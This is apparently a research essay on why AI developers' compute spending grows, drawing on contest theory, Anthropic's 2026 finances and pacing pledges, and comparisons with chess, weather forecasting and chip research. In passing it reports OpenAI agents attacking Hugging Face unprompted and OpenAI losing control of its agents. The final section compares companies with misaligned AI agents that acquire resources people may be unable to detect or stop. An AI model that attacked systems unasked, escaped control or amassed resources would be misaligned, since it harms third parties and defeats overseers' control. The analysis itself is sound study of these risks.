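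Anthropic has since committed itself to much larger purchases. Its October prospectus left the total blank, so press estimates ranged from $542–567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $807 billion. The amended version of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 2026. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments because they have no fixed amount (National Law Review, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*).

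At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes in the next 12 months. It must also pay its staff and the cloud companies that resell its models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concluded that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments, and that slowing growth might mean demand is close to saturation. Anthropic can leave some of the contracts early. Either side can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $269 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

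Anthropic is funding this with money from investors as well as customers. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they closed just over $97 the next day, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. A private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). All six make, design or rent out AI chips, so they benefit when Anthropic buys more compute. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of the value of AI than money from investors who have nothing to sell to the company.

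A windfall like Anthropic's share sale could show whether a developer has reached its satiation point. The sale raised about $105 billion, enough to pay for more than two and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate. A large increase in spending soon afterwards would suggest that a lack of money had been limiting the company's purchases. But Anthropic had signed most of its contracts before the sale, so the new money may pay for purchases it had already planned.

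Factors other than commercial value also affect Anthropic's decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It isn't yet clear how the company would act on this promise if slowing down put its contracts at risk.

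### The size of the economy

If Amodei's figures are right, the size of the economy would cap the growth in compute fairly soon. He estimated that the industry would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, and that the amount added would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

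Two more years of tripling would bring the cost to $27–40 trillion in 2031. A third year would take it past the $50 trillion a year that Patel gave as a rough figure for all human wages. Patel objected that AI would make the economy grow, so the limit would rise. Amodei agreed. But even at 20% a year, the fastest growth he expected, the economy would take about six years to triple.

Amodei expected that once compute took up as large a share of the economy as it could, developers would spend about as much on each new model as on the last and get further improvements from better algorithms. Their spending would then look like that of an actor with fixed stakes, even if they would buy more compute with a larger budget.

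## How much of the growth does competition explain?

Competition can explain why developers spend a large share of what they expect to earn, but on its own it explains little of the yearly growth in their spending. The lone actor in the earlier formulas stopped buying compute when the last unit cost as much as the value it added. A developer with rivals gains more from that unit, because a better model may win customers from another company.

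### A contest for a prize

In a contest, several parties spend money to win a prize, and nobody gets the money back. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980. Suppose *n* developers compete for a prize worth *V*. In the form that Konrad (2007) gives, a developer with compute *C*ᵢ wins with probability

*C*ᵢ^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m* + … + *C*ₙ^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how strongly the odds respond to relative effort. If one of two developers has twice the other's compute, its chance of winning is 59% when *m* is 0.5, 67% when *m* is 1 and 80% when *m* is 2. Corchón's *The theory of contests* uses an *m* of 1, which makes each party's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort.

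This formula suits logarithmic returns. Suppose a developer's capability is *β* ln *C* plus a random amount for luck in research, and the most capable model wins. If the luck follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance of winning is exactly this formula, with *m* equal to *β* divided by the scale of that distribution. Each doubling of compute then multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

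Raising compute by 1% raises a developer's chance *P* by about *m*·*P*(1 − *P*) percentage points. The developer does best when its spending equals *mV*·*P*(1 − *P*). With *n* equal rivals, each has a chance of 1/*n* and spends

*mV*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

Two equal rivals each spend *mV*/4, and four each spend 3*mV*/16. If the prize *V* is $40 billion and *m* is 1, two rivals spend $10 billion each and four spend $7.5 billion each.

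| Equal rivals (*m* = 1) | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected profit | Highest *m* at which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* | 0.25*V* | 2 |
| 4 | 0.19*V* | 0.75*V* | 0.06*V* | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.09*V* | 0.9*V* | 0.01*V* | 1.11 |

The formula applies only up to a limit, because a developer can always stay out and spend nothing. It will compete only if its expected prize, *V*/*n*, covers its spending, which requires *m* to be at most *n*/(*n* − 1). With two rivals and *m* at 3, each would spend three-quarters of the prize under the formula for an even chance of winning it. Above the limit, no fixed amount is stable if all the rivals spend it. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) analyses related contests in which two contestants fight several battles at once. In these contests, both vary their spending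 at random when *m* is high enough.

The table also assumes that rivals pay the same price for compute. The condition in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) for two rivals with different costs implies that both spend the same amount of money. If one pays half as much per unit and *m* is 1, it gets twice the compute and a two-thirds chance of winning, and each spends 0.22*V* instead of 0.25*V*. So when one developer has cheaper chips, both spend slightly less, because the race is less close.

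### Why a fixed prize gives flat spending

If all four rivals double their compute, each spends twice as much and still has a one-in-four chance of winning. Their customers do get better models.

Under this formula, a race does not by itself make spending climb without end. If *V*, *m* and *n* stay the same, each developer spends the same amount every year, and falling chip prices only give everyone more compute for the money. A contest therefore gives each developer fixed stakes, *k* = *mV*(*n* − 1)/*n*², in place of the *k* it would have alone.

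New rivals raise total spending, but not by much. When *m* is 1, going from two rivals to very many only doubles the total, from half the prize to nearly all of it. Hartley (2001) found the same limit for a wider class of contests, including ones with unequal rivals, as long as returns diminish and the first units of effort aren't infinitely productive. Each developer spends less as more join. A one-off doubling can't account for years of 3.5-fold growth.

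The result holds even if a better model is worth more. Suppose the winner's prize is *V*·*C*^*b*, so that value rises as a power of compute, as it does for the lone developer. The lone developer spends the fraction *b* of the value it produces. With *n* equal rivals, each spends the fraction *b* + *m*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the value it can expect. If *b* is 0.46, *m* is 0.5 and there are four rivals, competition raises the fraction from 46% to about 84%. But as compute gets cheaper, spending grows at the same rate with or without competition, because the rivals all increase their compute together and so their odds of winning don't change.

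Spending can still grow under competition if something else is growing. If the prize rises 3.5-fold a year, so does each rival's spending. This is the commercial-value explanation again, except that rivalry makes developers spend a larger share of that value. Competition can also raise a developer's stakes well above its budget, in which case its spending grows as fast as investors and customers supply money.

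### The dollar auction

Spending can also grow when rivals respond to each other step by step. In a game the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Suppose bids rise in 5-cent steps, and one bidder has offered 95 cents when the other offers a dollar. The first bidder loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 if the other then gives up. The raise adds 10 cents to what the bidder must pay, so it is worthwhile if the other bidder has more than a one-in-ten chance of giving up. The same calculation applies at $2.95 and $3.00, because the earlier bids are lost either way. Each raise can therefore look sensible even as the two bidders together pay several dollars for a one-dollar prize.

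Logarithmic returns make escalation harder to sustain. A developer that wants a lead of a given number of points needs a fixed multiple of its rival's compute, so suppose that each bid for the dollar must double the last one, starting at 1 cent. When the bids are 32 and 64 cents, the lower bidder must add 96 cents to reach $1.28, which is worthwhile only if the other is almost certain to stop. The other would then have to add $1.92 to reach $2.56, which is more than the dollar it could win, so the bidding ends by the eighth bid.

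So escalation can keep spending growing exponentially for long only if the prize grows too, or if the bidders think it does. A developer that comes second also loses less than a losing bidder in the auction, because it can still sell its model and reuse its chips. Its long-term contracts are more like the auction, since it must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it wins customers.

### What executives say about rivals

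Patel brought up competition when he pressed Amodei on why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion a year. Patel replied that it would "if your competitor is buying a trillion." Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players were buying.

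In the contest model, either man could be right, depending on the size of the prize. With two developers and *m* = 1, a developer's best response to a rival that spends *Y* is √(*VY*) − *Y*, where *V* is the prize. This rises with *Y* until *Y* reaches a quarter of the prize, and then falls. If the prize is $2 trillion and the rival doubles its spending from $500 billion to $1 trillion, the best response falls from $500 billion to about $414 billion. If the prize is $6 trillion, it rises from about $1.23 trillion to $1.45 trillion. Once the rival spends $1 trillion, a further increase gives a developer reason to spend more only if it thinks the prize is worth more than about $4 trillion.

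Executives of companies with large existing businesses worry more about buying too little compute than too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. This was partly for a reason unrelated to competition, as he expected Google to find other uses for any spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because it would leave a company out of position if extremely capable AI came early. Alphabet and Meta could survive a mistake of that size, whereas Amodei thought that being off by a year could end Anthropic. The same competition can therefore lead companies to spend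 very different amounts.

Amodei has also described strong competitive pressure, saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Automating AI research is central to Anthropic's business plan, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Statements to investors like these also help to justify the spending, so they are weaker evidence than what companies do when a rival pulls ahead.

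OpenAI declared a "code red" in late 2025 after Google launched Gemini 3. Amodei said that Anthropic had felt no need for one because it had optimised its models for businesses, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025). Developers that serve different customers compete less directly, which weakens the pressure to match each other.

Amodei expects AI developers to make profits despite competition. He compared the industry to cloud computing, where high costs of entry leave three or perhaps four companies, and said that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He had in mind the Cournot model, in which each company decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Suppose a service costs $2 to provide, the most any customer would pay is $10, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. One seller would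 charge $6, three would each charge $4 and earn $2 on each sale, and a hundred would charge about $2.08.

Patel objected that there were already three leading companies and that they weren't making a profit. Amodei answered that each model already made a profit, but the cost of training a larger successor hid it. He expected competing companies to keep raising their research budgets until that growth levelled off. Patel pointed out that a developer can charge a margin only while its model is better than the alternatives. A developer would then have to keep training new models to maintain its position, but it could do so on a constant budget, as in the contest with a fixed prize.

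### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei argued that competition was pushing the whole industry too fast, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked.

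His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own. It would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Limiting the rate of progress would require coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. Competitors would need an exemption from US antitrust law even to discuss such limits. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that giving outsiders access would not itself slow Anthropic down, and that every part of the plan that would do so depended on others.

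This is what one would expect if rivalry keeps the pace high. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice some. Mowshowitz read the prospectus the same way, concluding that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and various OpenAI executives have suggested that leading developers should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow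 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In the contest model, an agreement to cut spending would be attractive but hard to keep. If four equal rivals, with *m* at 1, all cut their spending by a fifth, their odds stay the same and each one's expected profit rises by 60%. But once the others have cut, each rival does best by spending 47% more than the agreed amount, which raises its own profit by about another 8%. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves a general version of this for contests in which every player has a single best amount to spend, given what the others do. Players in these contests "cannot collude to reduce effort", even with a mediator who recommends what each should do, if they are free to decide in advance to ignore the advice.

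That proof covers a contest played once. Developers compete repeatedly, so they could punish one that broke an agreement if they found out. Amodei's evaluators could help them find out, and he called them the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace. Governments could also enforce limits by law, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

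### Are the calls for pacing strategic?

Some critics think that the developers want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" and treated the warnings about danger as part of Anthropic's marketing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that if rules apply only to developers that can afford large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and keep everyone else out (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which supports this reading.

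The contest arithmetic gives the critics some support, because the rivals in the example gain 60% in profit from a joint cut even if AI poses no danger. This is why such agreements get close antitrust scrutiny. Anthropic also had its own reason to want a slowdown, since a company that has just lost ground benefits when everyone slows down. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter against OpenAI and others, whose models had improved relative to its own.

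Other critics complain that the proposals ask too little of Anthropic. But Anthropic later delayed its own models before any rule required it to, which a company that wanted only a moat would have no need to do. The two motives can also coexist, and which is stronger matters little for explaining growth. A joint slowdown is profitable only if rivals push each other to spend more than they would choose together, so the strategic reading assumes that competition raises spending, as Amodei's account does. The exception would be a company that blames its rivals for a pace it wants anyway. Ruling that out requires looking at what developers do when nobody else has agreed to slow down.

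### Pauses without an agreement

Both leading developers stopped some of their training in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployed models for two weeks, and in its post *Path to Astra* it said it had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents by then, so it may have paused partly to avoid further attacks, lawsuits and regulation, which a company without rivals would also have wanted to avoid.

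Anthropic's delay is a cleaner test because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. On 30 November 2026, he announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't far enough along. It had also suspended general releases of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports these measures.

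Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is modest compared with the growth of compute, since at fivefold growth a year the largest training run grows by about a fifth in six weeks. In the contest with four equal rivals, a developer that alone cuts its spending by a fifth loses only about 3% of its expected profit, because near the most profitable level of spending, the money saved almost makes up for the lower chance of winning. If it halved its spending, it would lose about 21%. Short pauses are therefore compatible with strong rivalry. They show that competition doesn't force a developer to run at full speed at every moment, but a developer might still be unable to slow down by much for long.

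Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives a rough idea of how far a developer will go alone. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. UNN attributed the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step that Anthropic might extend, so some of the gap may reflect caution about an untested rule. The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

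Amodei does not think that Anthropic could escape the race by leading it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's safety practices spread because recruits and customers demand them of its rivals. He admitted that this works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded more harshly that Anthropic's approach leads others to race for more capable AI as well as for better safety. In the contest model, too, a developer that catches up with a leader increases total spending, because developers spend the most when the race is close.

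None of Anthropic's announced measures reduces the compute it has committed to buying. Chips it doesn't use for training in November can serve customers or run safety tests, so a developer can slow model development and still keep acquiring compute. The 2026 pauses are therefore much weaker evidence about how much compute developers would want without rivals than about how fast they will train while their rivals keep going.

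## Do people in other fields with logarithmic returns behave the same way?

In other fields where each doubling of resources brings a similar gain, people mostly haven't behaved like AI developers. Some have kept their spending almost flat, some have raised it slowly, and some spent heavily until they reached a goal and then cut back. Many of these fields have weaker rivalry or fewer customers than AI development, but if logarithmic returns alone made people multiply their resources, it should happen there too.

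### Five fields that depend on compute

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records on computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. In all five, steady gains took exponentially more compute. Differences in compute accounted for 49% of the variation in performance in Go, and for up to 94% in weather forecasting.

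The way these programs work helps to explain the pattern. A chess program looks ahead at possible moves. If each player always had 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would take 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead would take a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much compute.

| Field | Who pays | Gain per doubling of compute | Growth in compute per year |
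|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | IBM and other program developers | 73 Elo points | 38% |
| Go | Research groups, Google DeepMind | 74 Elo points | 95% |
| US weather forecasts | Taxpayers | 0.1°F less error | 51% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | The company | 13 percentage points more successful wells | 70% |
| Protein folding | Research groups, Google DeepMind | 2 points out of 100 | 145% |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The protein-folding row comes from five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson's team reviewed reported their compute. BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data. Thompson's team also ran a stricter test, comparing changes in compute with changes in performance. In that test, the gain in chess from ten times the compute fell from 242 Elo points to 93, and only the three-day weather forecasts still showed a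 clear effect.

Forecasters relied on engineers' experiments for evidence that compute causes the improvement in forecasts. For example, US forecasters can test whether a faster computer would help by letting a calculation that normally gets one hour run for two on their current computer. They use the results in funding applications.

### How much cheaper chips paid for

As chips get cheaper, a lone actor with fixed stakes buys more compute without spending more, so growth in compute alone doesn't show a greater willingness to pay. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the cost of compute rose enormously in all five fields, but they had actual system costs only for chess and Go.

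In chess, they estimated that hardware improved by about 48% a year for the same money. Compute grew by 38% a year, so cheaper hardware more than accounted for the growth over the whole record. For Go, they reported that the cost of a given amount of compute dropped 117% a year. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that compute per dollar rose by 117%, also faster than compute grew. But spending on both games rose steeply before important matches, which these averages hide.

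Applying the chess figure to the other fields implies that spending grew by roughly 2% a year for US weather forecasting, 15% for BP and 66% for protein folding. The protein-folding figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five programs. Two of those are versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, so the figure also partly reflects a frontier developer's spending. Thompson's team found that no published price index came close to fitting the systems it could check, so this method is crude.

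BP had good commercial reasons to spend more. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so avoiding a few dry ones can pay for a very large computer. The easiest places to drill also run out, so much of the spending went on making up for harder drilling. With the same compute, BP's success rate would have fallen by about 14 percentage points a year, and the growth in its compute added back only about 10.

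### Two weather services

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) comes close to being a lone actor with fixed stakes. In May 2002, it announced a nine-year lease of an IBM supercomputer for $224.4 million, or about $25 million a year (NOAA, 2002). Under the contract, the system would be 48 times as powerful as the old one by October 2009. NOAA's compute could therefore grow exponentially at a price agreed in advance.

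The next contract had a ceiling of $502 million over ten years, according to Nextgov's *IBM snags $500 million supercomputer contract from NOAA* (2011). Its successor has a ceiling of $505.2 million, also over ten years, according to Washington Technology's *General Dynamics takes out incumbent for $505M NOAA weather computer contract* (2020). The ceiling barely changed in nine years, so its real value fell with inflation. NOAA also spent well below it, with orders under the 2011 contract totaling about $249 million after eight years, or about $30 million a year, according to Washington Technology.

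NOAA's forecasters could use more compute. Many weather scientists want models with blocks one kilometre wide, which Thompson and colleagues report would take 2,000 times as much. If spending stayed flat and hardware improved 48% a year, getting there would take about 19 years. The scientists may want exponentially more compute, but their funders haven't been willing to spend exponentially more money on it.

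One of NOAA's larger computing upgrades cost $44.5 million, and $25 million of that came from a relief law that Congress passed after Hurricane Sandy, according to the US Department of Commerce. The storm presumably made better forecasts seem more valuable to Congress without changing how much extra compute improves them.

The British government did raise its spending sharply. In 2014 the Met Office, the national weather service, confirmed plans for a £97 million supercomputer 13 times faster than its existing one, according to Physics Today's *UK’s Met Office plans upgrade for weather-forecasting supercomputer* (2014). The next investment was up to £1.2 billion for 2022 to 2032, including £854 million for the computing itself, according to the Met Office's *Up to £1.2billion for weather and climate supercomputer* (2020). If the £97 million covered about seven years of use, yearly spending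 on computing rose about sixfold, from £14 million to £85 million, or about 30% a year over seven years. The two contracts may not cover the same costs, though, and one increase doesn't show whether spending will keep growing.

The Met Office's own estimate of the benefits may explain why the government was willing to pay more. Computer Weekly's *Met Office's new supercomputer to deliver £2bn of socio-economic benefits* reported that the agency hoped the £97 million machine would bring the British economy £2 billion between 2016 and 2020. If that is what 13 times the compute added, and the benefit was logarithmic, the stakes were £2 billion divided by ln 13, or about £780 million over five years. A lone actor would have spent that much, eight times what the government paid. Even the new budget comes to only about £430 million over five years, so the government may have been moving towards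 its satiation point but still been some way below it. But the Met Office had an interest in a high estimate, and a government has many other uses for its money.

Weather forecasting also involves some rivalry and sales. The British government expected its new computer to be the world's most advanced for weather and climate, and the Met Office had to operate on a commercial basis.

### Chess after Kasparov

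The cost of the computers used for chess rose until IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and 1997, and has fallen since. Before the matches, the Deep Blue team estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points, and used this estimate to plan the hardware it needed to beat Kasparov. Chess programs kept improving afterwards, and by July 2021 the best had a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest any human has reached.

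Programs could still improve, so the value of improving them had probably fallen. Beating the champion was worth a lot to IBM, but another 200 rating points would have brought no comparable benefit. Returns in rating points were logarithmic, but the benefit to the people paying was nearly capped. Better algorithms also made expensive machines less necessary. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level.

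Spending on Go peaked when developers pursued similar goals. In 2008, the developers of MoGo ran a new search method on supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much compute as Deep Blue to beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history.

Funders can also stop because the price rises. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after its estimated cost more than doubled. Physicists still wanted the results, but Congress couldn't respond to the higher price by buying a little less, as a buyer of compute can, because a partly built collider is of little use. Pressure to cut the federal budget also played a part, so the case is weak evidence about returns.

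### Researchers and ideas

Chip research looks more like AI development. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is about 7% a year, or a doubling about every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so each doubling of researchers went with about five doublings of transistors.

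Chip companies therefore kept multiplying their research effort to maintain a steady rate of improvement. But that effort grew far more slowly than AI developers' training costs, which have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the companies could fund it from sales.

Critics dispute whether returns to research were falling at all. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, pointed out that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number. They also objected that Bloom's team used percentage growth to measure ideas in chips but years of life saved in medicine. In both cases the team chose a measure that had grown steadily, so its productivity estimates mostly reflected the number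 of researchers.

This is a serious objection to comparing fields, and to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. It weakens the semiconductor result less, because keeping the same doubling time did take many more researchers. If chip companies and their customers valued each doubling equally, their returns to research were falling.

Two later studies found no general decline in companies' research productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that patents per unit of research input have been increasing, but that companies now grow less for a given growth in patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can file more of them without inventing more.

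*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids that problem by measuring productivity directly. It uses data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that returns to research and development rose sharply, but that new ideas increasingly made rivals' technology obsolete. If so, company research is a poor test of how people respond to falling returns, because the returns may not be falling and rivalry gives companies another reason to spend.

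Publicly funded science has less commercial rivalry. But Rescher's law of logarithmic returns can't show how its funders respond to such returns, because he inferred the law partly from the growth in their funding. In a field with flat funding, he would have had no exponential growth to reason from. He attributed the law to the limits of scientific instruments, but Cotton-Barratt thought this explanation would apply only in fairly restricted areas.

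Cotton-Barratt suggests that science funding grows because the economy grows, and a field that gets a constant share of the economy receives exponentially more money. Funders who give a field a constant share are following the fixed-share rule. In his illustration, spending on medical research rises 3% a year and life expectancy rises six months a decade, so spending doubles about every 23 years and each doubling adds about 14 months of life expectancy.

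### The companies that drop out

Because frontier developers are identified by their scale, companies that stop scaling up drop out of the record. Suppose 20 companies start training large models, and each year a fifth of those still scaling up decide that a bigger run isn't worth the money. After six years, about five are still scaling up. A chart of the five largest runs would show unbroken growth, although three-quarters of the companies had stopped.

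Some AI companies have stopped competing to build larger models. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 its chief executive and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, and it turned to selling AI services to businesses. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with different personalities, announced in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models, as its founders left for Google. These companies may have decided that larger models weren't worth the cost, or they may have been unable to raise enough money to compete. Their exits show their satiation points only in the first case, and outsiders can't easily tell which case applies.

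The comparison fields have a similar problem. Thompson and colleagues chose chess and Go because computer scientists had given them a lot of attention, and a field that people abandoned early wouldn't have left decades of data. The fields in their study should therefore look more persistent than fields in general, yet spending in chess still fell.

National weather services are less affected, because a country usually keeps its weather service whether or not it buys a bigger computer. This makes NOAA and the Met Office two of the better comparisons. One kept its spending nearly flat while the other increased it about sixfold, though both were buying compute for the same kind of forecast.

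Chess shows the same pattern over time. The relationship between compute and playing strength was roughly logarithmic before and after the Kasparov matches, but spending rose before them and fell after. Knowing that an actor has logarithmic returns is therefore not enough to predict whether its spending will rise, stay flat or fall. Those who raised their spending usually had a particular prize to win, a growing income or a problem that was getting harder. None of the fields with usable cost figures sustained anything like 3.5-fold growth a year.

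## What carries over from a company to an AI agent?

The similarities between developers and AI agents are too limited to fully support the argument. Premise 1, that a developer is a goal-directed actor, is roughly true of its executives, but suppliers and investors with their own goals also affect what it buys. Premise 5, that an AI agent would resemble a developer, is weaker, because growing sales and outside finance have pushed developers to multiply their compute and few agents would have either. An agent would most likely keep acquiring resources for reasons that mostly don't apply to developers, such as that acquiring more uses up very little of what it has and it has no other use for the rest.

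### Who decides how much compute a developer buys?

Anthropic behaves in some ways like a single actor with an aim. According to Forlini, it states in its prospectus that it is trying to raise its revenue per dollar of compute, and Amodei has explained its purchases by working out which mistakes would bankrupt it.

But other parties help decide how much compute Anthropic can buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to Anthropic, own part of it, compete with it and use its models. Forlini also lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

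A supplier that finances its customer gains from the sale itself, so the extra purchases serve the supplier's goal of selling chips. Suppose a developer has fixed stakes of $300 million, and a supplier passes back 20 cents of every dollar through cheap loans. The developer still spends $300 million of its own money, which now buys compute with a list price of $375 million. Treating the full $375 million as the developer's stakes would overestimate them by a quarter.

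Founders' beliefs matter too. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he thought it had perhaps a 50% chance of working. By February 2026 he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. If stakes are proportional to the chance of the prize, this change multiplied his stakes by only 1.8, so growing confidence explains little of a 3.5-fold annual rise in spending. Beliefs explain more of the difference between companies. An executive who put the chance at 5% would have an eighteenth of Amodei's stakes, even with the same goal and the same returns.

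Amodei also had the impression that some of his rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were committing $100 billion at a time because it sounded cool. He was defending his own smaller purchases and named nobody, so this is weak evidence. If he is right, premise 1 fails for those companies, and their spending is a poor guide to how an agent that weighs costs would respond to falling returns.

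### Companies as a model for misaligned AI

Writers compared companies with dangerous AI systems well before AI developers' recent spending on compute. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang discussed an imagined AI system that takes over the world to grow strawberries. He wrote that it grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. He concluded that people in the industry were projecting their own habits onto machines.

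AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses the comparison to argue against the fear of AI. Companies can do more than any individual, and their goals differ from human welfare, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. One can reply that companies consist of people, who can restrain them, that they aren't vastly more intelligent than everyone else, and that they pursue their goals less consistently than an AI system might. The article argues that the case for worrying about AI must then rest on those differences.

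The same differences limit what developers' spending can show about AI agents. Employees, boards and regulators can slow a company down, but an agent may have nobody inside it who objects. If an agent pursued its goal more consistently than a company does, it would also respond more precisely to its stakes and to the price of compute. Depending on both, it might buy far more compute than a company would or stop much sooner.

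### Eight differences between a developer and an AI agent

| | Developer | AI agent | Is the agent likelier to keep multiplying its resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Grow with sales and expectations | Depend on its goal, and may never grow | Less likely |
| Price and risk of acquisition | Market price, under contract | Possibly much lower, but people may shut it down | Likelier if people can't detect or stop it |
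| Budget and outside finance | Revenue, investors, suppliers' loans | What its operator allows, or what it can earn or take | Less likely |
| Other uses for the resource | Customers, engineers, payments to owners | Possibly none | Likelier |
| Rivals | A few close ones | Possibly none | Less likely, unless it could control nearly everything |
| Customers | Bring in more money as they multiply | None, unless it runs a business | Less likely |
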